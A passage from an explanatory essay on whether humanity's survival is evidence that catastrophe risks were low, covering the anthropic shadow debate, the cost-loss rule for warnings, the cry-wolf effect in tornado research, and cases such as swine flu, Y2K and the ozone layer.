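Suppose again that AI is equally likely to be harmless or to have an 80% chance of killing everyone. Humanity survives in 60 of 100 possible histories, and AI is harmless in 50 of those 60. It seems that a survivor who knows nothing else about AI should raise their confidence that it was harmless from 50% to 83%. Some scientists and philosophers disagree, arguing that survivors could not have observed anything except survival, so their survival is little or no evidence of how dangerous their past was.

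If they are right, no number of years without a terminal catastrophe can count against someone who warns of one. Otherwise, each such year makes that person's forecast a little less credible, as it does the dam engineer's.

### The anthropic shadow

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that estimates of catastrophe risk based on past frequencies are too low, because the record omits any catastrophe that would have left nobody to find it. The title is their name for these missing catastrophes. "Anthropic" reasoning takes account of the fact that observers can exist only under certain conditions.

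Their simplest model, which Ćirković had outlined in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), has one possible catastrophe, such as a volcanic eruption as large as Toba's in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago. The eruption has probability P of happening in some past period, and if it happens, humanity survives with probability Q. By Bayes' rule, people alive today should put the chance that it happened at

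PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Dividing the true probability P by this figure gives what the paper calls the overconfidence parameter:

(1 − P + PQ) / Q.

The paper's example sets P, the chance of an eruption, at 0.5 and Q, the chance of surviving one, at 0.1. At those rates, ten of 20 inhabited planets would have an eruption, and only one of those ten populations would survive. Of the 11 planets that still had people, one, or 9.1%, would have an eruption in its past. Dividing the true chance of 50% by 9.1% gives a parameter of 5.5, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the actual probability is 5.5 times the initial estimate.

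For rare catastrophes the parameter is close to 1/Q, where Q is the chance that humanity would survive the catastrophe. If P, the probability of the catastrophe, is 1%, the parameter is 1.1 when humanity would survive nine times in ten and 99 when it would survive one time in a hundred. The parameter grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues say we should have "no confidence" in estimates drawn from history for events that would certainly kill everyone.

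"Anthropic Shadow" describes a possible trace of survivorship bias in the Earth's craters, the largest of which are all old. A 100-kilometre asteroid that struck within the last million years would have left nobody to find its crater, so the absence of one does not show that such asteroids are rare. The bias is smaller when the evidence comes from events that didn't threaten anyone here, such as the exploding stars that astronomers count in other galaxies.

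Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) had already made a similar argument in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* about disasters that would destroy the Earth or the space around it. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light. They wrote that life's survival for nearly four billion years gives "a false sense of security". Even if vacuum decay sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, anyone alive to consider the risk would be in a region that had escaped so far.

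They looked for evidence that was unaffected by this selection. If such disasters were frequent, almost all civilisations would arise on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They compared that date with simulations of when habitable planets form and concluded that such disasters happen, on average, at most once every 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, and at most once every 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence.

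### Nets and centenarians

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the shadow makes essentially no difference to estimates of risk. What people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and whether they could have had different evidence doesn't matter in itself.

Thomas's test case extends the volcano model over many generations. Before each generation there is a chance P of an eruption, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack belongs to a late generation and wants to estimate P. He knows Q and can see from the rocks how often eruptions have happened, none of them fatal. Thomas claims that if the record is long enough, Jack should become confident that P is close to the frequency he sees, just as he would if counting heads in a long series of coin flips.

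The idea of the shadow gets much of its appeal from an analogy with fishing. Sarah's net has six-inch holes, so catching only fish longer than six inches gives her little or no evidence about smaller ones. Similarly, Jack could not have observed a fatal eruption. Thomas replies that this depends on how the net came to have those holes. If someone designed it to catch every fish in the pond, and Sarah knows this, then the size of the holes is strong evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she couldn't have caught one.

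Thomas makes the same point about survivorship bias, the mistake of treating survivors as typical of everyone who started out. David seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. He learns almost nothing about the diet from this, because he would probably have found ten such people even if it were unhealthy. But if he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence for it. Jack's survival might resemble either case, so the analogies alone can't show whether it is evidence that the risk was low.

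### From a coin to a volcano

To settle whether survival is evidence of low risk, Thomas starts with an ordinary coin and changes one feature at a time. Jacob flips a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. His dog, Gemma, gets excited by portraits, so each time she sees heads there is a known chance that she barks, but she never does. Her silence suggests that there were few heads, but Jacob has already counted them. Given that count, the coin's bias doesn't affect how likely she was to stay silent, so he can ignore her silence and use the frequency he counted.

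Next, Thomas replaces heads with eruptions and barks with fatal eruptions. Jill lives on Mars, where there is no danger of extinction, and studies the Earth's record. She would have been around to notice if life on Earth had ended. She learns how often eruptions happened and that none was fatal. Like Jacob, she should conclude that P is close to the observed frequency.

The last step is from Jill to Jack. They can share everything they know about the Earth and Mars, including how the risk works, what the rocks show and the fact that both of them exist. The only relevant difference left is that Jack knows "I am Jack" while Jill knows "I am Jill". Whatever the value of P, their shared knowledge leaves only those two possibilities open, and Thomas sees no reason for either to be more likely for some values of P than for others. So if Jill may treat the Earth's survival as evidence of low risk,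 Jack may too.

Some people feel that Jack differs from Jill because he could know without looking that no eruption had been fatal. Thomas answers that Jack first has to learn that he lives on Earth, because he can't rule out by reason alone that he is Jill.

### What the factor of 5.5 leaves out

Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the 5.5. If an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in each period and kills everyone nine times in ten, survivors will typically find eruptions in one period out of eleven. But it doesn't follow that people who find one eruption in eleven periods should estimate the chance at 50%, because planets that dangerous seldom have survivors.

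Suppose Jack's record covers exactly eleven periods and contains one eruption. He wants to compare an eruption risk of one in eleven per period with a risk of one in two. The chance of getting through eleven periods without a fatal eruption is 39% at the lower risk and 0.14% at the higher risk.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| **No fatal eruption in eleven periods** | 281 to 1 for the lower risk |
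| **Exactly one eruption, given that none was fatal** | 3.9 to 1 for the higher risk |
| **Both together** | 72 to 1 for the lower risk |

Getting one head in eleven flips would favour a one-in-eleven chance of heads over a fair coin by the same 72 to 1. The argument for the shadow uses only the middle row. Thomas compares this to base-rate neglect, the mistake of interpreting a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

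The 2010 paper also has a more general formula, which supports Thomas. If there are N occasions for a disaster, each with probability α, and each disaster is lethal with probability β, then the chance of surviving and seeing k disasters is

(number of ways to choose k occasions from N) × α^k (1 − α)^(N−k) × (1 − β)^k.

The lethality β appears only in the last factor, which does not contain α. So the value of α that makes the record most probable is k/N, the observed frequency, however deadly the disasters are.

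If Jack finds no eruptions, the observed frequency is zero, which is almost certainly too low. Thomas points out that the same is true of the observed frequency of heads when a coin has landed tails a thousand times in a row. People need to allow for events they haven't seen, as the rule of three does, whether or not those events would have killed them.

Thomas finds a similar omission in a 2019 study of human extinction by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, which favours a natural extinction risk of 1 in 100 million a year over one of 7 in 100,000 by about a million to one. But the three researchers worried that humans may have needed a long time to become capable of studying their past, in which case anyone who studies it will find a long record of survival. If humans reached that stage only recently, correcting for this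 removes nearly all the evidence. Thomas objects that the correction assumes humans survived long enough to reach that stage, which is itself evidence that the risk was low. Including that evidence restores the ratio to about a million to one.

### Sampling observers

Thomas expects some readers to dispute the step from Jacob to Jill. The result of Jacob's coin flip doesn't affect how many people will ever live, but a fatal eruption does, and that difference matters in some theories of anthropic reasoning.

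Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some group, called the reference class. Suppose the world contains either 10 people or 100, and Jacob is one of them either way. A person who doesn't know who he is has about a one-in-ten chance of being Jacob in the small world and one in a hundred in the large one. Learning that he is Jacob therefore favours the small world by ten to one. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), a person's own existence also makes a world more likely in proportion to its number of observers. That favours the large world by ten to one, so the two effects cancel.

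Thomas prefers not to rely on either. He thinks people in normal situations should match their confidence to the known chances. Someone who knows a coin is fair should be 50% confident that it will land heads, regardless of how many people will be born if it does. He doubts that this rule should depend on what somebody would think in the bizarre situation of having no idea who they were.

For readers who apply SSA or SIA, survival is also evidence of safety in these small examples. In a comment on Rose's forum post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), which discusses Thomas's paper, Trammell imagined a planet whose yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 50% or 10%. If the planet can last at most two years, someone who finds herself in the second year should lower her probability for the higher risk from 50% to 36% under either assumption. If it can last three years, someone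 in the second year should lower it to 40% under SSA and 36% under SIA. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, tried two planets that last up to two years each and got 38.5% under SSA.

Trammell attributes the small gap between SSA and SIA to the doomsday argument, which holds that humanity will probably end fairly soon because otherwise we would be unusually early among all the people who ever live. SSA partly supports that argument and so gives a higher starting estimate of the danger, but it still implies that people should lower the estimate as they survive.

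In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Toby Crisford found that the full shadow requires two assumptions. The first is that there are a great many inhabited planets, and the second is that the reference class includes only observers who live at the same point in their planet's history. Some observers will then be alive at that point however dangerous planets are, so being one of them is no surprise. This resembles David's search for people who have already reached 100.

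Crisford thinks the restriction on the reference class is hard to justify. It isn't clear whether "the same point" means 4.5 billion years after a planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began or 100,000 years after language did. Bostrom himself rejected the doomsday argument in his book *Anthropic Bias* because it depends too heavily on the choice of reference class, and by that standard the anthropic shadow should fail too.

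Even with this narrow reference class, the shadow appears only if every planet faces the same unknown risk. If some planets are dangerous and others safe, a larger share of the safe ones will still have people, so a random survivor is more likely to be on a safe one. The risk from volcanoes depends partly on a planet's geology, so our survival is evidence about the Earth's volcanic risk on almost any view. Vacuum decay is a better case for defenders of the shadow, since the laws of physics are presumably the same everywhere.

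In the same discussion, Scott Alexander asked how this fits with the familiar idea that most planets can't support life, and that we would be wrong to conclude from our own existence that habitable planets are common. Trammell replied that the Earth's long record is evidence about the Earth, not about other planets. As the record grows, we get more evidence that the Earth is hospitable and has not merely been lucky.

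### Do warners always look wrong to survivors?

The idea that survival proves nothing is still popular. *We live in the luckiest timeline*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that we can draw "basically zero insight" about existential risks from surviving events such as the Cuban Missile Crisis. Another post there, *"We've been fine before, so we'll be fine again" is a fallacy*, says survivors wear "alive-tinted glasses". Jessica Taylor's *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* criticises a common version of the argument, that even if nuclear war had wiped out humanity in 99% of possible worlds, you would still have been born in one where it hadn't.

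Applied to forecasters, the argument becomes a complaint that people who warn of extinction always appear wrong in worlds that survive. This is true, but it doesn't justify ignoring how wrong they appear. Anyone who looks is certain to see survival, but the lower the risk, the more likely it is that someone will be left to look.

Suppose the two engineers' dam would kill everyone who could ever hear of it if it failed. Imagine 2,000 such valleys, each a separate world. The warner's estimate of a 1% risk per year is correct in half of them, and the reassurer's estimate of 0.01% is correct in the other half. After thirty years, people are still alive in about 740 of the first thousand valleys and 997 of the second. The warner appears to have been wrong in all 1,737, but the reassurer is right in 57% of them. Thirty years without a failure would justify the same 57% confidence in the reassurer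 if the dam were an ordinary one, because the likelihood ratio is 1.35 to 1. On the view that survival is uninformative, the ratio is 1 to 1, and people in every valley should remain 50% confident in the reassurer.

Crisford shows why it would be dangerous to act on the view that survival is no evidence of low risk. Suppose one gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and another fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, point it at yourself, pull the trigger and survive. You must then play again, with either gun. On that view, you have no reason to prefer the gun in your hand. But players who keep the same gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about one in 1,000 for players who switch.

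Will Howard, another commenter under Rose's post, raised a subtler objection. In his game, a player draws balls from a jar, putting each one back, and dies if a ball is red. After an unknown number of draws, the player must choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% chance of death. Everyone who gets that far has seen only green balls. If they have drawn many times, they will all think the jar is safe and draw again, including those whose jars are dangerous. Howard argued that this made their evidence misleading in a way they could have predicted.

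He withdrew the objection after simulating the game, because the unlucky players are too few to change the best strategy. Suppose half the jars are 20% red and half are 2% red. After 20 draws, about 1% of the players with dangerous jars are still alive, compared with 67% of those with safer ones. The survivors' average risk from drawing again is 2.3%, well below the 10% alternative. The few survivors with dangerous jars will badly underestimate their risk, but they can't tell from their draws that their jars are different.

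So Thomas's argument holds, at least without Crisford's narrow reference class. Although survival was the only outcome people could have observed, it is still evidence that the risk was low, because survival was less likely if the risk was high. A commenter on Crisford's post had argued that people must use a "worm's-eye" probability, which takes their survival as given, but later stopped endorsing this view.

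The complaint about surviving worlds is partly right. One burst of an ordinary dam would favour the warner by 100 to 1, but nobody would survive the burst of a terminal dam to draw that conclusion. Survivors can therefore only see evidence from the dam's record that favours the reassurer. Knowing that they will be more confident next year if they are alive doesn't justify people in being more confident now, because they may not survive. In the AI example, the right estimate of the risk is 40% beforehand and 13% afterwards for those who survive.

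### Turchin's weaker shadow

In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) still defends a milder version. He accepts that safer universes produce more observers, and that under SIA this is a strong argument against extreme claims such as vacuum decay every 10,000 years. He thinks a bias of perhaps a factor of ten remains for dangers such as asteroids and runaway warming, and suggests it could be much larger.

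One of his reasons is that any habitable planet may have to face some dangers. Impacts may have given the Earth its Moon and its water, and probably cleared the way for mammals by killing the dinosaurs. If every planet that could produce people has to face asteroids, all inhabited planets have been somewhat lucky. Another reason is that lucky planets may outnumber safe ones. He imagines 10,000 planets where life has a 1% chance of surviving and 10 where it is certain to survive. About 100 of the dangerous planets and all 10 safe ones end up with observers, so an observer is probably on a lucky planet.

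The conclusion of this example is right, but survival is still informative. Before survival is taken into account, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that a given planet is dangerous. Among the survivors, they are 10 to 1. Survival has shifted the odds a hundredfold towards safety, as Thomas's view requires, and they still favour danger only because dangerous planets were so common at the start. Turchin cites computer modelling by Toby Tyrrell in which chance played a significant part in keeping Earth-like planets habitable. Results like that can justify a high initial estimate of the danger, which a long record without catastrophe then has to outweigh.

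Turchin worries less about natural disasters than about what he calls anthropic fragility. Even if natural disasters were much more frequent, we would probably still have millions of years. But a fragile system is like an overinflated balloon, which may last a while if nobody touches it but will burst if pricked. He fears that the Earth's climate may be long overdue for a catastrophe, and that greenhouse gas emissions could tip it into a state with an average temperature of about 65°C. He could make much of this case without appealing to the anthropic shadow, because a record of natural conditions includes little exposure to a new kind of human interference and so is weak evidence about its effects.

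Turchin also uses survival as evidence when the record is recent. He argues that if nuclear war typically broke out about ten years after nuclear weapons were invented, we would probably not be here to discuss it more than 75 years later. Our survival therefore makes a typical interval of 100 years more plausible than one of ten.

### How much depends on the dispute

The table compares a higher and a lower risk of a terminal catastrophe over four records, assuming that survival counts as evidence. Under the strongest version of the anthropic shadow, survival is not evidence about the risk, so every ratio in the last column would be 1 to 1.

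| Record without a terminal catastrophe | Higher risk | Lower risk | Odds for the lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **30 years below the dam** | 1% a year | 0.01% a year | 1.35 to 1 |
| **80 years with nuclear weapons** | 1% a year | 0.1% a year | 2 to 1 |
| **200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*** | 7 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 100 million a year | 1.2 million to 1 |
| **4 billion years of life on Earth** | Once in a billion years | Once in 10 billion years | 37 to 1 |

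For the dam, confidence in the reassurer is 57% if survival counts as evidence and 50% if it doesn't, a difference that would hardly change anyone's plans. The difference is much larger over 200,000 years, because survival for that long either makes it nearly certain that the higher risk estimate is wrong or provides no evidence at all.

Physicists have cited long records to argue that particle colliders are safe. Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out in 1983 that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years, at energies far above those of any collider, without destroying either. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this record should not reassure us, because nobody could have observed a different outcome, though it should if Thomas is right.

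Even here, other evidence reduces the difference that counting survival makes. Thomas applies his method to Tegmark and Bostrom's model and counts all 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang as time without vacuum decay nearby. This less than doubles the shortest plausible interval, from 2.5 billion years to about 4.5 billion. Tegmark and Bostrom had already put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year without counting survival as evidence, assuming that the relevant events occur naturally at least a thousand times as often as colliders cause them.

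Their limit does not generally cover disasters that need human technology, such as a war fought with engineered microbes. The long records don't cover them either, because nobody was exposed to a technology before it existed. If a technology has existed for ten years, and a warner puts its chance of killing everyone at 1% a year while a reassurer puts it at 0.01%, then on Thomas's view our survival over those ten years favours the reassurer by only 1.1 to 1.

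## False alarms worth raising and warnings that prevent the disaster

A year without the disaster is slight evidence that a warner's probability was too high. But a warning can be worth acting on even if nothing follows it, depending on how likely the disaster is, how much it would destroy, and how burdensome the precaution is.

### When a warning is worth acting on

Suppose that lowering the reservoir for a year costs C, and that it would prevent a loss of L in a year when the dam would otherwise burst. If the chance of a burst is p, the owners can pay C for certain or lose pL on average. They should act when pL is greater than C, which means when

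p > C / L.

Meteorologists have used this cost-loss rule since the 1950s. If lowering the water costs $1 million and a burst would cost $100 million, lowering it is justified once the probability of a burst reaches 1%. The warner's estimate is just high enough to justify that expense. The reassurer's estimate of 0.01% would justify spending only $10,000.

Now suppose a forecaster who always knows the right probability warns the owners of 100 such dams, each with a 1% chance of bursting. On average, one dam would have burst if the owners had not acted, and the other 99 warnings were false alarms. The owners still lost nothing by listening, because they spent $100 million to save $100 million. If the dams were riskier, a smaller share of the warnings would be false alarms and the owners would come out ahead.

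The rule assumes that the precaution works. If lowering the water would prevent only half the damage, L halves and the threshold doubles. For a terminal catastrophe, L is so large that the rule could justify almost any precaution at almost any probability, so people who accept the rule can still disagree about how small p is and whether the precaution would help.

The economist Talbot Page applied similar reasoning to environmental regulation in 1978. According to a National Academies report, he argued that when the possible harm from a product is many times its possible benefit, regulators may need only a reasonable doubt about its safety, not proof that harm is more likely than not.

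An experiment in LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014) shows how the rule conflicts with the hit rate. Students played the manager of a road crew for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt before a frost cost $5,000, so the threshold for salting was a 20% probability of frost. A computer advised the students when to salt, and LeClerc varied the probability that triggered this advice. There was frost on 18 of the nights. The table shows how a manager who always followed the advice would have done.

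| Advice to salt when the chance of frost is at least | False alarms | Frosts missed | Total cost | Nights on which the advice was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 | 0 | $56,000 | 37% |
| 20% | 29 of 45 | 2 | $55,000 | 48% |
| 30% | 18 of 30 | 6 | $60,000 | 60% |
| 40% | 8 of 15 | 11 | $70,000 | 68% |
| Never salt | none | 18 | $90,000 | 70% |

The cheapest advice was wrong on more than half the nights, while never salting would have been right most often and cost the most.

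### The swine flu programme

Public health officials faced a decision of this kind in 1976. Hansen and Tickner describe the case in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency. That January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the virus that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country and asked Congress for $135 million, but the epidemic never came.

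The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States about $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, spending $135 million on it was worthwhile once the chance of a pandemic reached about 2% to 3.5%. If it could have prevented only half the loss, the chance had to reach 4% to 7%.

The programme turned out to cost more than Ford expected. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was several times more common among vaccinated people. The government suspended the programme and later faced more than 4,100 lawsuits. Adding the legal costs and states' spending raises the threshold to roughly 3% to 6%, still assuming the vaccine would have prevented the whole loss. The earlier pandemics had killed about 70,000 and 33,000 Americans, so counting deaths as well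 as money does not obviously change the verdict. Hansen and Tickner think that even in hindsight the decision was not clearly wrong.

Ford's advisers could also have been right to raise the alarm but wrong about what to do, because the cost-loss rule has to be applied to each precaution separately. One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. This would have spared people the side effects if no epidemic came, but the head of the Center for Disease Control thought distribution would then take too long.

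### An excuse for any number of alarms

The AI researcher Katja Grace makes the same argument about wolves on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than responding to a false alarm, then up to 99 false alarms are worth tolerating to prevent one attack. The boy in the fable was lying, but people now say "crying wolf" about honest warnings too, and several have asked Grace whether AI safety researchers cried wolf about an earlier GPT model. She thinks that people who see real dangers keep quiet because they assume they will get only one chance to raise an alarm.

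Grace admits that this reasoning could excuse any number of false alarms. After each one, the alarmist can say that the danger was unlikely but still worth a precaution. She proposes collecting and scoring many predictions from each person or movement.

Written probabilities limit how often someone can excuse a false alarm as worth raising, because the rule of three applies to a list of unrelated warnings as well as to quiet years. If someone has given each of 300 disasters a 1% chance and none has happened, the probabilities were probably too high. Fourteen warnings at 20% each, with no disaster, would be about equally strong evidence of overestimation. But someone who has issued only three or four warnings of rare disasters can't fail this test, however badly they estimated the risk.

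### Whether people stop listening

A false alarm does further harm if it makes people ignore the next warning. Call the cost of that harm K. It arises only when no disaster follows, so a warning is worth giving when pL is greater than C + (1 − p)K, or

p > (C + K) / (L + K).

For the dam, the threshold rises from 1% to about 2% if K is $1 million, and to 10% if K is $10 million. At that higher threshold, people who would have warned at 1% should keep quiet about most of the dangers they see, so the actual size of K matters.

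Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes a town where the effect of false alarms seems to be large. Carnation, in Washington State, lies downstream of a dam and has had repeated false alarms from its sirens. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and waited for the residents, but "nobody's coming up", he said. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she thought waiting was probably the wrong decision.

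Most of the systematic evidence comes from tornadoes. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, roughly the same share as in Finley's forecasts of 1884. The share varies from place to place, so researchers can compare people who have heard many false alarms with people who have heard fewer.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms, allowing for factors such as tornado strength and warning time. Where the share of false alarms was higher by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between places, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. The evidence is strong in that it is based on actual casualties, but these figures don't show whether the victims had heard a warning and ignored it.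 Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways that the analysis missed.

Surveys of what people did after warnings have produced conflicting results. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people within a month of a tornado warning in their county. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or other protective action. Yet the county's actual share of false alarms did not predict how common people thought false alarms were. The difference is therefore hard to attribute simply to people knowing that the warnings were unreliable. They may have learned from experience without being able to estimate how often the alarms were false, or the counties may have differed in some other way.

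*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such difference in four online surveys of 4,162 adults in twelve southeastern states. Respondents guessed that 39% of local tornado warnings were false alarms, while the true average for their counties was about 87%. Neither the true share of false alarms nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted on a warning. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to later warnings and follow directions, though 44% said it would make them more critical of those warnings.

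These answers rely on people's memories and on their guesses about their own behaviour, which may be too flattering. Lim and colleagues also list several studies whose results conflict with theirs, including one in which people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter, and one in which both false alarms and misses reduced trust in the National Weather Service. On balance, false alarms probably do make some people less careful, but even the top of Simmons and Sutter's range is a far smaller effect than the one in the fable, where the farmers stop coming altogether.

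*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports the results of LeClerc's road-salting experiment, which controlled how many false alarms 354 students received. Students in the group with the most false alarms, where 68% of the advice to salt was wrong, made worse decisions than the others. Raising the threshold for advising salt from 20% to 30% reduced the share of false alarms from 64% to 60%, but made no significant difference to students' decisions, trust or how closely they followed the advice. At the 40% threshold, students rated the forecasts as most trustworthy, but the advice no longer affected how often they salted.

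Telling students the probability of frost helped more. Without advice, students made decisions with an expected cost of $1,084 a night. The economically best advice alone lowered that to $1,050, and adding the probability lowered it to $991 and made students more likely to follow the advice. Always following the advice would have had an expected cost of $920. This suggests that a warner can reduce K by stating the probability, instead of waiting until a disaster is more likely.

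The stakes were a few dollars, and the share of false alarms varied only between 53% and 68%. Warnings of a disaster with a 1% chance would be false alarms 99% of the time, and none of these studies tested a rate that high. In an earlier version of the game, where almost 60% of the advice to salt was a false alarm, students followed the advice for only three nights on average before abandoning it.

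American forecasters have nonetheless raised the threshold for issuing a tornado warning, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Their skill has not changed, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes. Simmons sees merit in this because of his findings on casualties. The change saves lives only if the people who now take warnings more seriously outnumber those who no longer get one.

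### When people act on the warning

Sometimes a disaster doesn't happen because people heeded the warning. Suppose the warner says a dam has a 50% chance of bursting this year, or 1% if the owners repair it. The reassurer says 0.01% in either case. If the owners do nothing and the dam holds, the likelihood ratio favours the reassurer by 2 to 1. If they repair it and it holds, the ratio is only 1.01 to 1, because both expected a repaired dam to hold. By repairing the dam, the owners lose the chance to learn from it whether the warner was right.

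They can still look for evidence that the engineers predicted differently. If other owners leave dams of the same design unrepaired, the warner expects half of them to burst. The repair crew may also find a deep crack in the wall. If the warner had given this a 90% chance and the reassurer 10%, finding the crack would favour the warner by 9 to 1, even though the dam never burst.

The swine flu programme had vaccinated only 40 million of about 200 million Americans when it stopped, and Hansen and Tickner report that the virus did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. Vaccinating a fifth of one country can't have kept the virus out of all the others, so the epidemic would not have come even without the programme.

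### Y2K

The evidence on Y2K is more mixed. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and fixing the fault, and there were only scattered failures when the new year came. Italy, Russia and South Korea had prepared much less than the United States or Britain, but they also had few serious problems. The European Environment Agency considered Y2K as a possible false alarm to study in future, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

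Suppose a warner had given each of those three countries a 50% chance of severe disruption, while a reassurer had given it almost none. A January without severe disruption in any of them would favour the reassurer by 8 to 1 only if the countries were three independent tests of what happens without repairs. They were not, because much of their software came from foreign companies that had already corrected it, and late starters could copy methods others had tested. Some of their essential services also depended less on computers.

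The comparison is therefore better evidence against predictions of general collapse than against the claim that the fault was real. Engineers could test for the fault directly by setting a computer's clock forward. A few uncorrected faults also did harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated pregnant women's ages after the date change, and more than 150 women received wrong estimates of their chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

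The repairs prevented some failures, but the experience of countries that did less suggests that others could have spent less without disaster. To learn how much less, researchers would have needed to compare repaired systems with otherwise similar unrepaired ones, and few organisations would have left an important system unrepaired for an experiment.

### The ozone layer

The warning about the ozone layer is easier to check because the damage began before governments acted. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply each spring. Later measurements showed that the ozone was disappearing where a reactive form of chlorine was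 abundant. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut CFC production. Chlorine levels have since declined, and the Antarctic ozone layer has begun to recover.

The ozone layer's recovery is evidence for the warning. The chemists' theory implied that the thinning would slowly reverse after CFC production fell, whereas someone who thought the thinning was natural had no reason to expect that. The dam's owners would have similar evidence if seepage through the wall had been getting faster every year and then stopped after the repair the warner recommended.

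The size of the disaster the treaty prevented is less certain. CHE (2013), a presentation for the Collaborative on Health and the Environment, cites a United Nations estimate of 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts avoided. Nobody can count cases that didn't happen, so such figures depend on assumptions about how much CFC use would have grown without the treaty and how people would have responded as the damage became obvious.

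### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Some critics of environmental regulation still called the ozone warning a false alarm in the 1990s. It is one of 88 such cases that Hansen and Tickner collected, mostly from a few books by critics, to find out how often regulators had taken precautions against a danger that did not exist.

They called an alarm unfounded only if a regulator had acted on it and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the suspected risk was absent. To judge the evidence, they looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for reviews by national agencies, and finally at individual studies. If expert panels disagreed, they usually did not call the alarm unfounded.

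| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The evidence was unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only some of the possible harms | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The precaution involved a trade-off with another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| The alarm was unfounded | 4 | Swine flu |

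The other three unfounded alarms concerned saccharin, irradiated food and a disease of maize. Saccharin had caused bladder cancer in rats, and scientists concluded only later that the process behind it does not apply to humans. The maize disease, southern corn leaf blight, returned in 1971 as the US Department of Agriculture had expected, but did much less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather. Hansen and Tickner argue that nobody could have known in advance that these dangers would not materialise.

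They conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid justified precautions. But their count of four false alarms depends heavily on their definition. The alarm about the MMR vaccine led some British parents not to vaccinate their children, and large studies found no link with autism. Their definition excludes this false alarm because health agencies continued to recommend the vaccine. If all 32 alarms with unsettled evidence also proved unfounded, the share of unfounded alarms would rise from 5% to 41%, or to 53% if the 11 unregulated ones were unfounded too.

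The standard of proof also makes it hard to declare an alarm unfounded, because it is difficult to show that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category of "probably not carcinogenic". A risk could more easily count as real. Hansen and Tickner accepted the warning about acid rain because it had damaged some highly sensitive forests, although most forests were not known to be affected. Their verdict shows that there was a danger, but not that the people who warned of it judged its size correctly.

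Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, made this objection to an earlier version of the review, arguing that its criteria could label even non-existent risks "real", for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious upper limits as true values, or statistical associations as proof of cause. Hansen and Tickner admit that such judgements are partly subjective and that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but they stand by the main result.

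Hansen and Tickner's publisher, the European Environment Agency, also had a position in the dispute. In the same volume, the agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes much of the opposition to precaution to "vested interests", and Hansen and Tickner suggest that industry deliberately spread claims of over-regulation. Their verdicts may still be right, but the borderline cases are worth checking.

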